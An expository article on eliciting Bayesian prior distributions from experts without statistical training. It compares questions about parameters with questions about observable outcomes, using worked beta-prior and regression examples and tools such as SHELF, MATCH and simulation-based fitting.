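# Eliciting prior beliefs from non-statisticians: asking about parameters or about outcomes, and judging the result

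## What a prior is and what an expert is asked to supply

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about unknown quantities with probabilities and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data come in. The prior is the probability distribution that describes this uncertainty before the data are included. Prior elicitation is the process of drawing out what a knowledgeable person believes about an uncertain quantity and writing it down as a prior. The person best placed to supply this knowledge often has no training in statistics. According to Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, research on how to elicit priors from such people goes back to the 1960s, but few people who build statistical models routinely use the resulting methods.

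### Two examples

In example A, a hospital is about to try a new treatment, and each patient either responds to it or does not. The response rate, θ, is the share of all such patients who would respond. Nobody ever observes θ, and statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a parameter. An outcome, written y, is something that people can observe and measure, here a patient's response (many papers say "observable"). The data model is the assumed distribution of outcomes for any given value of the parameters. In example A, each patient responds with probability θ, independently of the others. If θ were 0.35, ten patients would most often include three or four responders, and about 1.3% of the time they would include none.

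A doctor who has treated many similar patients knows something about θ, though not its exact value. Suppose she thinks 0.35 is a fair guess and would not be very surprised by 0.2 or 0.5. A prior expresses this belief as a probability distribution over θ that she commits to before anyone sees the trial's data. Her prior is Beta(7, 13), a member of the beta family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, a and b, called hyperparameters, specify each member of the family. The mean is a/(a + b), here 7/20 = 0.35. The standard deviation of her prior is about 0.10, and 95% of its probability lies between roughly 0.16 and 0.57.

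*Prior distributions*, a chapter of the Bayesian software textbook The BUGS Book, interprets a beta prior as "implicit data". Beta(7, 13), for example, carries as much information as 7 responders among 20 earlier patients. The count depends slightly on which distribution is taken to represent knowing nothing. If it is the flat distribution, the same prior is equivalent to 6 responders among 18.

Example B has a teacher, a class and a straight line:

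score = α + β × (weekly study hours) + error

The outcome is a student's exam score, out of 100. The parameters are the intercept α (the expected score of a student who does not study), the slope β (the expected difference in score per additional weekly hour of study) and σ, the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how much scores vary around the line among students who study the same hours. A prior has to cover all three. For the slope, it might be a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The teacher may have marked a thousand exams, but she has never seen a slope. Mikkola and colleagues point out that the weight of a star has meaning outside any statistical model, whereas parameters in the social sciences often have meaning only within their model. The parameters in Example B are closer to the second kind, and such parameters cause much of the difficulty in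 elicitation.

### From the prior to the posterior, and to predictions

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data are observed. The posterior p(θ | y) is proportional to p(y | θ) × p(θ). For each value of θ, we multiply its prior probability by the probability of the observed data under the data model at that value, then rescale so that everything adds up to one. In example A, this means adding one to a for each responder and one to b for each non-responder.

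The prior also has consequences before any data arrive. Together with the data model it implies a distribution of outcomes, the prior predictive distribution:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The integral averages the probability of the outcome y over every possible response rate, weighting each rate by its prior probability. A computer can approximate it by drawing a response rate from the prior, simulating ten patients at that rate, counting the responders, and repeating this thousands of times. Under Beta(7, 13), about 3.2% of these simulated groups contain no responders, compared with 1.3% if the rate were known to be exactly 0.35. The percentage is higher because the doctor is uncertain about the rate, and some of the rates she considers possible are low. So a prior on θ, which nobody can observe, always implies predictions about the kind of patients the doctor sees every day.

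### Who asks, who answers, and in what order

The expert is the person whose beliefs the prior should express. The facilitator asks the questions and turns the answers into a distribution. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, adds a modeler, who will use the prior, and a statistician, who trains the expert in probability and gives feedback, but notes that one person commonly fills several of these roles. Mikkola and colleagues allow software to act as the facilitator. A scientist who wants to quantify her own knowledge is both expert and facilitator, and O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, thinks she should take the same care as she would with anyone else.

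O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, whose guidance The BUGS Book adopts, hold that people construct their probabilities in response to the questioning. The literature gives little support to the idea that the doctor already has a distribution in her head for the facilitator to copy out. Jessica Hullman, in *Elicitation from different perspectives*, concludes that it is hard to check whether a method has recovered the beliefs someone held beforehand, since asking may have produced them. Careless questions also shift the answers, for instance when the expert starts from a number mentioned in the question. The facilitator's choices therefore affect the prior, which is one reason to follow a set procedure.

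*elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) describes four stages, taken from a 2005 review by Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan. Here is how they apply to example A.

1. Setup. The facilitator chooses the expert, the data model and the quantities to ask about. Which patients count, and what counts as a response after how many weeks? Two doctors who disagree about θ may simply have different patients in mind.
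2. Elicitation. The doctor answers questions. She supplies a few summaries, say a best guess of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and nobody expects her to draw the whole curve.
3. Fitting. The facilitator finds a distribution that matches the answers. For a beta prior with mean m and variance v, the sum a + b equals m(1 − m)/v − 1, and a is m times that sum. With the doctor's numbers the sum is 21.75. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for documenting priors in clinical trials, works through exactly this case and arrives at Beta(7.61, 14.14). Beta(7, 13) is a tidier near neighbour, with a standard deviation of 0.104.
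4. Checking adequacy. The facilitator plays the result back. Does the doctor accept that θ has a 95% chance of lying between 0.16 and 0.57? Would no responders among ten patients surprise her as much as a 3.2% chance implies? If she objects, they return to an earlier stage.

The last step makes the process a loop. Pitcan likewise has the facilitator eliciting, fitting and assessing in repeated rounds.

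### How much a prior contains

Beta(7, 13) is an informative prior because it represents substantial knowledge and pulls the posterior towards it. A non-informative prior is meant to add nothing to the data. For a response rate, the usual candidate is Beta(1, 1), which is flat from 0 to 1. Weakly informative priors lie in between. Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2025), in *PriorWeaver*, describe them as deliberately containing less information than might be available. In example A, Beta(1.75, 3.25) would be weakly informative, since it keeps the doctor's mean of 0.35 but gives it the weight of five patients instead of twenty.

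The BUGS Book argues that "non-informative" is a poor name because every prior contains some information. A prior that is flat for one quantity can favour some values of another. For example, someone who claims to have no idea about θ, the probability that a patient responds, might adopt a flat prior on it. That person presumably has no idea about θ² either, which is the chance that the next two patients both respond. But the flat prior on θ puts half its probability on values of θ² below a quarter.

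Very wide priors can go wrong more visibly in example B. If the slope has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, ten extra hours of weekly study change the expected score by an amount whose standard deviation is 1,000 points, on an exam with a maximum score of 100. Mikkola and colleagues advise against practically flat priors like this one, which cause problems in the later analysis.

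The categories of prior have no agreed boundaries, and Xiao and colleagues find limited guidance on where to draw them or when to prefer each type. The distinction matters in drug regulation, where an informative prior usually requires more justification. After the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026, the industry group PhRMA asked the agency to define its categories of prior or point to literature that does, as the regulatory news service RAPS reported.

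### When the effort pays

Elicitation takes an expert's time and a facilitator's skill, and Example A shows when it changes almost nothing. Suppose half the patients respond, first in a trial of 10 and then in a trial of 1,000. The table gives the mean of θ with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Data | Doctor's prior, Beta(7, 13) | Flat prior, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.35 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.29) |
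| 5 of 10 respond | 0.40 (0.09) | 0.50 (0.14) |
| 500 of 1,000 respond | 0.497 (0.016) | 0.500 (0.016) |

After ten patients, the doctor's prior still supplies two thirds of the information, since it is equivalent to 20 patients, and it shifts the estimate by ten percentage points. After a thousand patients, it supplies about 2%, and the two analyses practically agree. Spending an afternoon eliciting the prior would therefore have been worthwhile only in the small trial.

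Small trials are fairly common. When the FDA announced its guidance, it singled out rare and pediatric conditions, where there are few patients to recruit. In *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a company wants the probability that its new security system will fail. It has no data on failures because no breach has happened yet. A first breach would provide only one observation, and the company would then probably change the system, so the old prior would no longer apply. In such a case, the decision depends almost entirely on what the experts supply.

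The conclusion drawn from a trial with few deaths can depend heavily on whose prior is used, as The BUGS Book shows by reanalysing the GREAT trial. That trial randomised 311 heart-attack patients to the drug anistreplase or to placebo, and only 36 died, 13 of 163 on the drug and 23 of 148 on placebo. With vague priors, the estimated odds of death on the drug are about 0.47 times those on placebo, a surprisingly large benefit. A senior cardiologist, who knew of three earlier trials, had thought a 15 to 20% reduction in mortality highly plausible, and both no benefit and a 40% reduction unlikely. With that opinion as the prior, the ratio is about 0.73. A sceptical prior, centred on no effect, gives about 0.69, with a 95% interval that no longer excludes zero benefit.

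The number of observations is only a rough guide, though. A large dataset can still contain little information about a particular parameter, such as how much hospitals differ when the data cover only a few of them. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), warns that in this situation even a supposedly non-informative prior may have a large effect on the estimates. The BUGS Book suggests that if the choice among vague priors changes the answer, the data are too weak to be used alone, and the analyst should stop trying to be non-informative. Elicitation is then worth the effort if someone has relevant knowledge. Where good historical data exist, an analyst may be able to build the prior from those instead.

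### What to ask about

Researchers disagree about what the facilitator should ask the expert. One option is to ask about θ directly, which in example B means asking the teacher how many points an extra weekly hour is worth and how sure she is. The alternative is to ask about y, the scores she would expect from students who study five hours, and infer a prior from her answers. Bockting and Bürkner write that answers about parameters can constrain a prior well, but that experts often cannot interpret the parameters. They say questions about outcomes are easier to answer but may leave the prior only loosely constrained. Pitcan, like Xiao and colleagues, would rather have the expert supply concrete cases, such as a handful of imagined students with their hours and scores. Xiao and colleagues see little consensus on whether questions about parameters or about outcomes help people express what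 they know, or on which interfaces do. Mikkola and colleagues report that statisticians still debate whether elicitation should depend on the data model at all.

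## The case for asking about parameters

The most direct way to learn what the doctor in example A believes about θ is to ask her about θ. Her answers then describe the prior itself, so the facilitator doesn't have to reconstruct it from answers to other questions. Kadane and Wolfson (1998) call asking about parameters structural elicitation in *Experiences in Elicitation*.

Asking about parameters is also quick. A computer can find two hyperparameters that match three answers in a fraction of a second, and Mikkola and colleagues note that such one-shot methods fit easily into practical work. Methods that work back from outcomes may have to recompute the prior predictive distribution repeatedly while the expert waits. Falconer and colleagues describe these methods as more complex and slower to carry out.

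Asking the doctor about θ directly also avoids the need for a data model. Suppose the facilitator instead asks her how many of the next ten patients will respond. She is unsure partly because she doesn't know θ and partly because any ten patients vary by chance. To separate the two, the facilitator has to assume a data model, for instance that patients respond independently. If patients on the same ward in fact tend to do well or badly together, that assumption distorts the prior. A prior elicited on θ avoids this problem, as long as θ still means the share of all such patients who would respond.

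All of this assumes that the expert has beliefs about the parameter. Kadane and Wolfson hold that the approach suits fields whose experts already think in parameters, such as economics. An economist may well have spent years arguing about a price elasticity (the percentage by which demand changes when a price rises by 1%) and be as familiar with it as the doctor is with a response rate.

### Asking for quantiles

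The facilitator usually asks for a few quantiles, the values below which a stated share of the probability lies. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), guidance from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives detailed wording. The following questions adapt that wording to example A.

1. Range. Between which values could θ possibly lie? The doctor says 0 and 1.
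2. Median. At what value is θ as likely to be below as above? She says 0.34.
3. Lower quartile. Where would you divide the stretch from 0 to 0.34 so that θ is equally likely to lie in either part? Dstl suggests framing this as a bet: the divider is in the right place when she would as happily stake £10 on one part as on the other. She says 0.28.
4. Upper quartile. The same question for the stretch from 0.34 to 1. She says 0.42.
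5. Consistency. Do the four intervals now seem equally likely? Would she bet as readily on θ lying between 0.28 and 0.42 as on its lying outside? If not, she changes an answer.

A variant is to ask for tertiles, which divide the range into three equally likely parts. Someone whose belief was exactly Beta(7, 13) would put them at about 0.30 and 0.39.

### Fitting a distribution to the answers

The facilitator now looks for the beta distribution that comes closest to the three answers. Write F(x) for the probability that a Beta(a, b) distribution gives to values of θ below x. The least-squares method, as Morris, Oakley and Crowe (2014), in *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*, set it out, chooses a and b to make this sum as small as possible:

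[F(0.28) − 0.25]² + [F(0.34) − 0.50]² + [F(0.42) − 0.75]²

Each bracket is the gap between the probability that the fitted curve gives and the one the doctor stated. Beta(7, 13) does well:

| Value of θ | Doctor's probability of a lower value | Under Beta(7, 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.266 |
| 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.482 |
| 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.752 |

The squared gaps add up to about 0.0006. The exact minimum is near Beta(7.4, 13.8), which is equivalent to data from 21 patients instead of 20, and no doctor could tell the two curves apart.

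Three answers are one more than a beta distribution needs, so in general no choice of a and b matches all of them. Mikkola and colleagues consider it desirable to have more answers than needed, because people's answers are imprecise and a distribution that fits several of them approximately is likely to represent the belief better than one that fits the minimum number exactly.

The fit is sensitive to changes in a single answer, however. If the doctor raises her upper quartile from 0.42 to 0.48 and keeps her other answers, the best fit becomes roughly Beta(3.8, 6.4), which carries the weight of about ten patients, half as many as before. Oakley (2021), in *Getting Started with SHELF*, gives a similar example about a candidate's share of the vote. Quartiles of 25, 30 and 35% lead to Beta(11.6, 26.7), and raising the last one to 40% leads to Beta(5.45, 11.6), so the weight falls from 38 cases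 to 17. The change also moves the fit away from answers that nobody revised. The second fit gives a share below 25% a probability of 0.283, although the stated figure was 0.25.

The facilitator shows the fitted distribution to the expert before accepting it. Oakley's second fit gives a 90% probability that the share lies between 15.2% and 51.2%, and about a one in twenty chance that it is above 51%. An expert who thinks a share that high is far less likely can go back and change a quartile.

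The prior also depends on which family of distributions the analyst chooses. Stefan, Evans and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Practical Challenges and Methodological Flexibility in Prior Elicitation*, point out that very different curves can pass through the same three quartiles. In Oakley's example, a log Student-t distribution fits the second set of answers best. It has a long right tail, and its 95% quantile is 64.1%, compared with 51.2% for the beta. Oakley accepts the beta anyway, partly because a share of the vote can't leave the range from 0 to 100%. That is a sensible reason, but it didn't come from the expert. So the claim that her answers are the prior holds for the middle of the distribution and gets weaker towards the tails.

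### Probabilities for intervals, and chips in bins

The facilitator can also fix the values and ask for the probabilities. In the fixed-interval method, as Mikkola and colleagues describe it, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a most likely value, then assigns probabilities to five intervals built from them. As before, least squares gives the fitted distribution, here by minimizing the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

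The intervals have to suit the expert. In MATCH, the web tool that Morris and colleagues built, the expert by default gives the probabilities that a proportion lies below 0.25, below 0.5 and above 0.75. With a belief of Beta(7, 13), the doctor would answer about 17%, 92% and practically zero. The last answer gives almost no information about the shape of her belief, so a facilitator would do better to move the boundaries, which the tool allows. In a hybrid method, the facilitator avoids this problem by asking for the median first and placing the intervals around it.

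The roulette method, which Sheila Gore proposed in 1987, dispenses with stated probabilities altogether. The facilitator divides the range into bins of equal width, and the expert distributes a fixed number of chips among them. Dstl suggests ten bins and between ten and twenty chips. With twenty chips, each one stands for 5% of the probability. If the doctor's belief were Beta(7, 13), the nearest she could get with bins a tenth wide is this:

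| Response rate | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.5–0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The facilitator reads off the cumulative shares (5%, 30%, 65% and so on) and fits a distribution to them. Chips are coarse, and anything much less likely than 5% gets none. Beta(7, 13) puts about 1% of its probability above 0.6, and the table can't show it. Still, Morris and colleagues report that in their experience users tend to find this method the easiest. (Experiments comparing the formats come later, under "Which ways of asking people handle best".)

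People tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever bins or intervals they see. O'Hagan tested this on one of his training courses, as he reports in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. Participants gave probabilities for the number of medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw "less than 60" as a single category gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw the same range split in two gave the halves a combined average of 0.104. The sample was small, and O'Hagan presents the result as supportive only, but its direction agrees with older research. It suggests that in the roulette method, a generous range with many empty bins will lead people to spread their chips outwards, making the prior too wide.

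### Why the questions avoid means, variances and extreme values

Penn's software accepts quantiles and roulette, and also a mean and a standard deviation, the summaries used in section 1. But the doctor has to come up with the standard deviation, which is difficult.

People judge variances badly but proportions well. In the experiments that Dstl summarises, they seemed to judge spread relative to the average, so their estimates of the variance fell as the average rose. A difference of five points looks small around 500 and large around 20, though the variance is the same. In a 1961 experiment on proportions, Shuford projected grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each and asked viewers what share had been red. Their average estimate was usually within 5% of the truth.

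Means are hard to estimate when a quantity is skewed. If most hospital stays last three days and a few last sixty, the long stays pull the mean well above the median. In Peterson and Miller's 1964 study, people who saw highly skewed samples estimated the median and the most common value reasonably accurately, but their estimates of the mean were too close to the median. The distinction hardly matters for Beta(7, 13), which has a median of 0.345 and a mean of 0.35.

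Dstl cautions that the participants in these experiments had a sample in front of them, whereas an expert stating a prior does not. It assumes that the same difficulties arise without a sample, which is plausible, but the experiments did not test this.

Extreme quantiles are hard for a different reason. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport. Some had to give a journey time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others one they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups said about 90 minutes on average. They seem to have given a time that felt safe, whatever probability they were asked for. Quartiles avoid this problem because people only have to judge equal odds.

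Quartile questions can still elicit the wrong value. Dstl advises facilitators who want the median to ask for the "most likely" proportion, so as not to confuse the expert. But the most likely value is the mode. For Beta(7, 13) the mode is 0.333, which is close enough to the median, but it wouldn't be for a strongly skewed belief. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that people asked for a median may give the mean instead.

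### SHELF, MATCH and sliders

The best-known set of tools is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. It includes templates for running and recording a session and software for fitting distributions, and its most recent R package dates from April 2026. SHELF is mainly for groups. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons, and then agree on one set of judgements, to which the facilitator fits a distribution. Using SHELF with one expert requires only trivial changes.

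MATCH runs an earlier version of the SHELF code on a web page. The expert drags dividers along a coloured bar or stacks chips in a grid, and the tool fits six families of distribution, reports which fits best and displays any two percentiles for her to check. Several people can join the same session from different places, so a facilitator can watch and advise over a video call. Kahle, Stamey and colleagues, in *Facilitated Prior Elicitation with the Wolfram CDF*, call the interface simple but find it surprisingly difficult for first-time users, partly because the methods have unfamiliar names.

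Kahle and colleagues prefer to ask two plainer questions, one about the person's best guess and one about the biggest value the proportion could reasonably have. Their program treats the first answer as the mode and the second as the 95% quantile. For Beta(7, 13) those would be 0.33 and 0.53. This is appealingly simple, but the second question asks for the kind of extreme value that O'Hagan's drivers couldn't tell apart from "almost sure". Kahle and colleagues also show that some pairs of answers fit no beta distribution and others fit two. With only two answers, there is also no extra answer to reveal a mistake.

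With a slider tool, the expert adjusts the distribution directly. In *Prior elicitation*, Jones and Johnson (2014) use an ordinary spreadsheet with scroll bars that change the hyperparameters and redraw the curve as the expert moves them. She stops when the curve looks right. Because no fitting step remains, this is probably the purest form of the approach. But she must read a probability density correctly, and Mikkola and colleagues cite research showing that even people with statistical training can have trouble with that.

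### Parameters the expert has never thought about

The main objection to asking about parameters is that regression coefficients, unlike response rates, often mean little to the expert. She will probably answer anyway. Mikkola and colleagues observe that people state probabilities when asked, even if they have given them little thought.

Logarithmic scales make this worse. Suppose a hospital models the number of patients who come to its emergency department each night, and one parameter is the logarithm of the expected number. Its prior is normal with mean 3.6 and standard deviation 0.4. A nurse who has worked there for twenty years would have no idea whether to agree.

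The facilitator can respond by re-expressing the parameter as something the nurse knows. Undoing the logarithm turns 3.6 into a median of about 37 patients a night, with half the probability between 28 and 48 and 95% between 17 and 80. The nurse can dispute those numbers. The facilitator can also ask for her median and quartiles in patients, then take logarithms of her answers before fitting. This works because the logarithm keeps values in the same order, so the median in patients becomes the median on the log scale. Means don't convert this way (the mean here is about 40 patients, not 37), which is another reason to ask for quantiles.

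Many coefficients can be handled the same way. The teacher's slope β in example B is the difference in average score between students who study five hours a week and students who study four. In the emergency department model, a coefficient of 0.2 for Fridays means 22% more patients than on other nights. When a study compares two drugs, the facilitator can ask how effective the first is and then how the second compares with it, which also helps with dependence between the two answers.

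A re-expressed question still concerns an average over all such nights, students or patients, but the expert may answer about particular ones. Suppose the doctor's belief about θ is Beta(7, 13), but she takes the question to be about the share of responders among her next ten patients. The standard deviation she reports is then 0.18 instead of 0.10, because it includes the chance variation in which ten patients she sees. If neither she nor the person asking notices the misunderstanding, the prior fitted to her mean of 0.35 and this standard deviation will be Beta(2.1, 3.9), which carries the weight of six patients instead of twenty.

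Other models have no single translation between parameters and outcomes. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds (the logit scale). A coefficient of 0.7 doubles the odds, which raises a patient's chance of responding from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. The nurse or doctor can't convert the coefficient to percentage points without knowing the starting probability, which depends on the model's other parameters.

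Parameters that describe variation are harder still to ask about. To elicit σ from the teacher, the facilitator might ask how wide a range would cover the middle half of the scores among students who study equally long. If she says 16 points, σ is about 12. But that question is about scores, and converting her answer to σ relies on the data model's assumption that errors are normally distributed, so the elicitation is no longer independent of a data model. SHELF's developers have published separate methods for eliciting variances and differences between studies, but SHELF has no templates for them.

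Mikkola and colleagues give neural networks, which can have thousands of parameters with no interpretation, as the extreme case. Rewording the questions won't help with these, and an expert can only contribute what she knows about the outcomes.

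## The case for asking about observable outcomes

A nurse who doesn't understand the logarithm of an expected count can still say whether 90 patients in one night would be unusual. In a 1980 paper on linear regression, Joseph Kadane and colleagues argued that even experienced observers struggle with questions about parameters. They asked for quantiles of outcomes instead and worked back from the answers to a prior on the coefficients. Other statisticians concluded that experts should assess only observable quantities.

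Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, add that nobody can judge a prior apart from its data model. When a facilitator elicits one parameter at a time, each prior may look sensible while the combination is unreasonable. Suppose the teacher in example B gives normal priors to the intercept (mean 40, standard deviation 10) and the slope (mean 2, standard deviation 1), and sets σ to 12. Together these imply that more than one in five students who study 20 hours a week will score above the maximum of 100. She could hardly have predicted this from her three separate answers, but she would reject it immediately if she saw it. Hartmann and colleagues think an expert should always have some idea of which outcomes are plausible.

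### Parameters as devices for prediction

More fundamentally, some statisticians prefer to ask about outcomes because they doubt that parameters are real. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, defined a person's probability through the bets she would accept, and a bet makes sense only if somebody can settle it. Nobody could settle the £10 bets that Dstl suggests for quartile questions, because they are bets on the parameter θ, but a bet on the number of responders among the next 20 patients can be settled once the last result is in.

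De Finetti also showed how a prior on θ can arise from beliefs about patients alone. Suppose the doctor regards her patients as exchangeable, meaning that her probability for a sequence of results depends on how many patients respond and not on which ones. If she would hold to this for a series of any length, there must be a distribution p(θ) such that her probability for any particular sequence with k responders among n patients equals

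∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(θ) dθ

That is the probability she would get by drawing a response rate from a prior and then treating the patients as independent. So a doctor who has never thought about response rates still has beliefs that correspond to a prior on one. If that prior is Beta(7, 13), she gives the next patient a 0.35 chance of responding, and if he responds, she gives the patient after him a 0.38 chance. On de Finetti's reading, the prior is only a compact record of such expectations. Seymour Geisser similarly treated parameters mostly as devices for making predictions in his 1993 book *Predictive Inference*.

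It doesn't follow that a facilitator should ask only about outcomes. Even if θ is a device, it can still be the quickest thing to ask about, since "the share of such patients who would respond" is close to a count of them. The argument also has less force for a quantity like the weight of a star, which few people would call a device. And de Finetti's theorem assumes that the doctor has a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes, whereas a facilitator gets only a few answers, which may fit more than one prior (a later section discusses this).

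### From an expected count to a beta prior

For a response rate, the facilitator can ask just a few questions about a count. *Assessment of a Beta Prior Distribution* (Chaloner and Duncan, 1983) describes an interactive computer scheme for this. According to Hahn's summary in *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC*, the expert first names the most likely value and then judges how likely other values are compared with it.

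In example A, the facilitator asks the doctor how many of the next 20 patients will most likely respond, and she says seven. The facilitator then asks how likely six and eight are compared with seven. The doctor thinks six is just as likely and eight is about nine tenths as likely.

With a Beta(a, b) prior, the number of responders follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is the prior predictive distribution for this data model. Among n patients, the probability of k + 1 responders divided by the probability of k responders is

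(n − k)(a + k) / [(k + 1)(b + n − k − 1)]

Her comparisons therefore give two equations:

14(a + 6) / [7(b + 13)] = 1

13(a + 7) / [8(b + 12)] = 0.9

The first equation simplifies to b = 2a − 1. Substituting this into the second gives a prior of about Beta(8.4, 15.9), which has a mean of 0.35 and as much weight as data from 24 patients. This prior is close to Beta(7, 13), under which eight responders are 0.91 times as likely as seven.

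The prior is very sensitive to her last answer. An answer of 0.95 would have given Beta(3.4, 5.7), with the weight of nine patients, while 0.85 would have given Beta(27, 53), with the weight of 80. No beta prior fits an answer below about 0.81, because chance alone spreads the count enough to make eight responders 0.81 times as likely as seven, even if the response rate is known to be exactly one third. Her uncertainty about θ has little effect on comparisons between neighbouring counts, so asking about counts further from seven is more informative. Twelve responders are 0.26 times as likely as seven under Beta(7, 13), but only 0.05 times as likely if the rate is known to be one third.

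This helps explain a result from 1988. *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* simulated errors in the expert's answers and found that Chaloner and Duncan's method appeared more sensitive to them than the paper's own method, which was based on imaginary results. Errors of this size are likely in practice. *Elicitation of a beta prior for bayesian inference in clinical trials* reports that medical investigators can seldom state the quantities behind a prior precisely.

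If a new answer conflicted with earlier ones, Chaloner and Duncan's program had the expert revise the new one. They also argued that starting from the most likely value suits the way people judge uncertainty, which is to fix on one number and adjust from there. Hahn objected that holding later answers to earlier ones makes sense only if the earlier ones were right. If an expert starts with a mistake, the program may make it hard for her to correct it.

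### Probabilities for ranges of outcomes

Hartmann and colleagues allow for imprecise answers in the fitting itself. The facilitator divides the possible outcomes into regions that cover everything without overlapping, and the expert gives a probability for each. Here are four regions for the next 20 patients, with answers the doctor might give and the probabilities that two candidate priors imply:

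| Responders among 20 | Doctor's answer | Under Beta(7, 13) | Under the flat prior, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 10% | 11.6% | 19.0% |
| 4–6 | 35% | 33.9% | 14.3% |
| 7–9 | 35% | 34.5% | 14.3% |
| 10–20 | 20% | 20.0% | 52.4% |

Hartmann and colleagues then treat her four answers as a noisy measurement of what she believes. They model the answers with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one, and centre it on the probabilities that a candidate prior implies. A precision parameter controls how tightly answers cluster around that centre. At a precision of 100, an answer typically misses an implied value of 35% by about 5 percentage points. A program then searches for the hyperparameters and precision that make the doctor's answers most probable.

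The estimated precision also measures fit. With n regions, it is approximately (n − 1)/2 divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the implied and stated probabilities, which is zero only when the two agree. For the doctor's answers, the precision is about 1,000 under Beta(7, 13) and about 4 under the flat prior. Beta(8.4, 15.6) fits better still, so the search would settle on a prior with slightly more weight than Beta(7, 13). If the precision stays low even for the best prior, the expert may be answering erratically, or she may hold a coherent belief that no prior in the chosen family can express. The precision alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

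Hartmann and colleagues adapted the SHELF software so that the expert can express her probabilities by stating quantiles of the outcome or by stacking chips on ranges of it. For a regression model, she does this for several sets of predictor values and can divide the outcome into different ranges for each set.

### Fitting a prior by simulation

The beta prior is convenient because a formula gives its prior predictive probabilities exactly. Most models have no such formula, and Mikkola and colleagues found that nearly all the research on asking about outcomes is tied to specific models. Simulation avoids this restriction. *Simulation-Based Prior Knowledge Elicitation for Parametric Bayesian Models* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2023) sets up the search for a prior as a loop. Suppose the doctor gives quartiles of 5, 7 and 9 responders among the next 20 patients.

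1. Propose hyperparameters. The program might start from the flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 1.
2. Draw a large number of response rates from that prior.
3. For each rate, simulate 20 patients and count the responders.
4. Compute from these counts the same summaries that the doctor gave. For the flat prior, the quartiles are 5, 10 and 15.
5. Measure the mismatch. Adding up the squared differences gives 0 + 9 + 36 = 45.
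6. Adjust a and b to reduce the mismatch, and return to step 2.

Three points that such a search might pass through look like this:

| Prior | Quartiles of responders among 20 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 5, 10, 15 | 45 |
| Beta(2, 4) | 3, 6, 9 | 5 |
| Beta(7, 13) | 5, 7, 9 | 0 |

The loop could equally well have stopped at Beta(8.4, 15.6), which also has a mismatch of zero.

Bockting and colleagues replace the squared differences with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. Their version is twice the average distance between the model's values and the expert's, minus the average distance within each set. It is zero when the sets are identical. The measure works for a whole histogram as well as for a few quantiles, so the expert can answer in whatever form suits her. If she answers several questions, the program takes a weighted sum of the mismatches and raises the weight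 of any answer whose mismatch is shrinking slowly.

In step 6, the program must work out which way to adjust the prior. For the teacher's slope, it can write each simulated value as m + s × z, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior and z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Holding z fixed, it can calculate how a small change in m or s would shift every simulated score, and therefore the mismatch. This is harder with counts because a patient either responds or doesn't, so a tiny change in θ usually changes nothing and gives no direction. During the fitting, the program replaces these all-or-nothing results with smooth approximations.

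The same loop can handle questions about parameters. If the doctor has also given quartiles for θ, the program compares them with the rates from step 2, before it simulates any patients. A facilitator can therefore mix the two kinds of question. Bockting and Bürkner built their Python package elicito around this flexibility, so a user can change the model, the questions, the type of prior or the mismatch measure without rebuilding the rest. To check the fitting, they recommend comparing the expert's answers with the fitted ones in their original units, since it is hard to say whether a mismatch of 0.02 is small. They also recommend watching the spread of the prior during the search. If it collapses towards zero, the answers probably contain too little information to guide the fit.

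### Dropping the choice of family

All the methods so far require someone to choose a family of priors, but the expert's belief may not belong to it. Hahn cites a 1971 study by Staël von Holstein that found some evidence of people trying to express distributions outside the beta family. Some of them may have made mistakes, but others may have held beliefs that no beta distribution matches.

*Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024) removes the need for this choice. A normalizing flow takes draws from a simple distribution, here a standard normal for each parameter, and passes them through a chain of reversible transformations. Neural networks control these transformations, which can produce a distribution of almost any shape. The loop stays the same, except that the program now adjusts the networks' roughly 200,000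 weights; a beta prior, by comparison, has two hyperparameters. Because every transformation is reversible, the program can also compute the density of the resulting prior at any point. The flow produces one joint prior for all the parameters, so beliefs about them can depend on each other.

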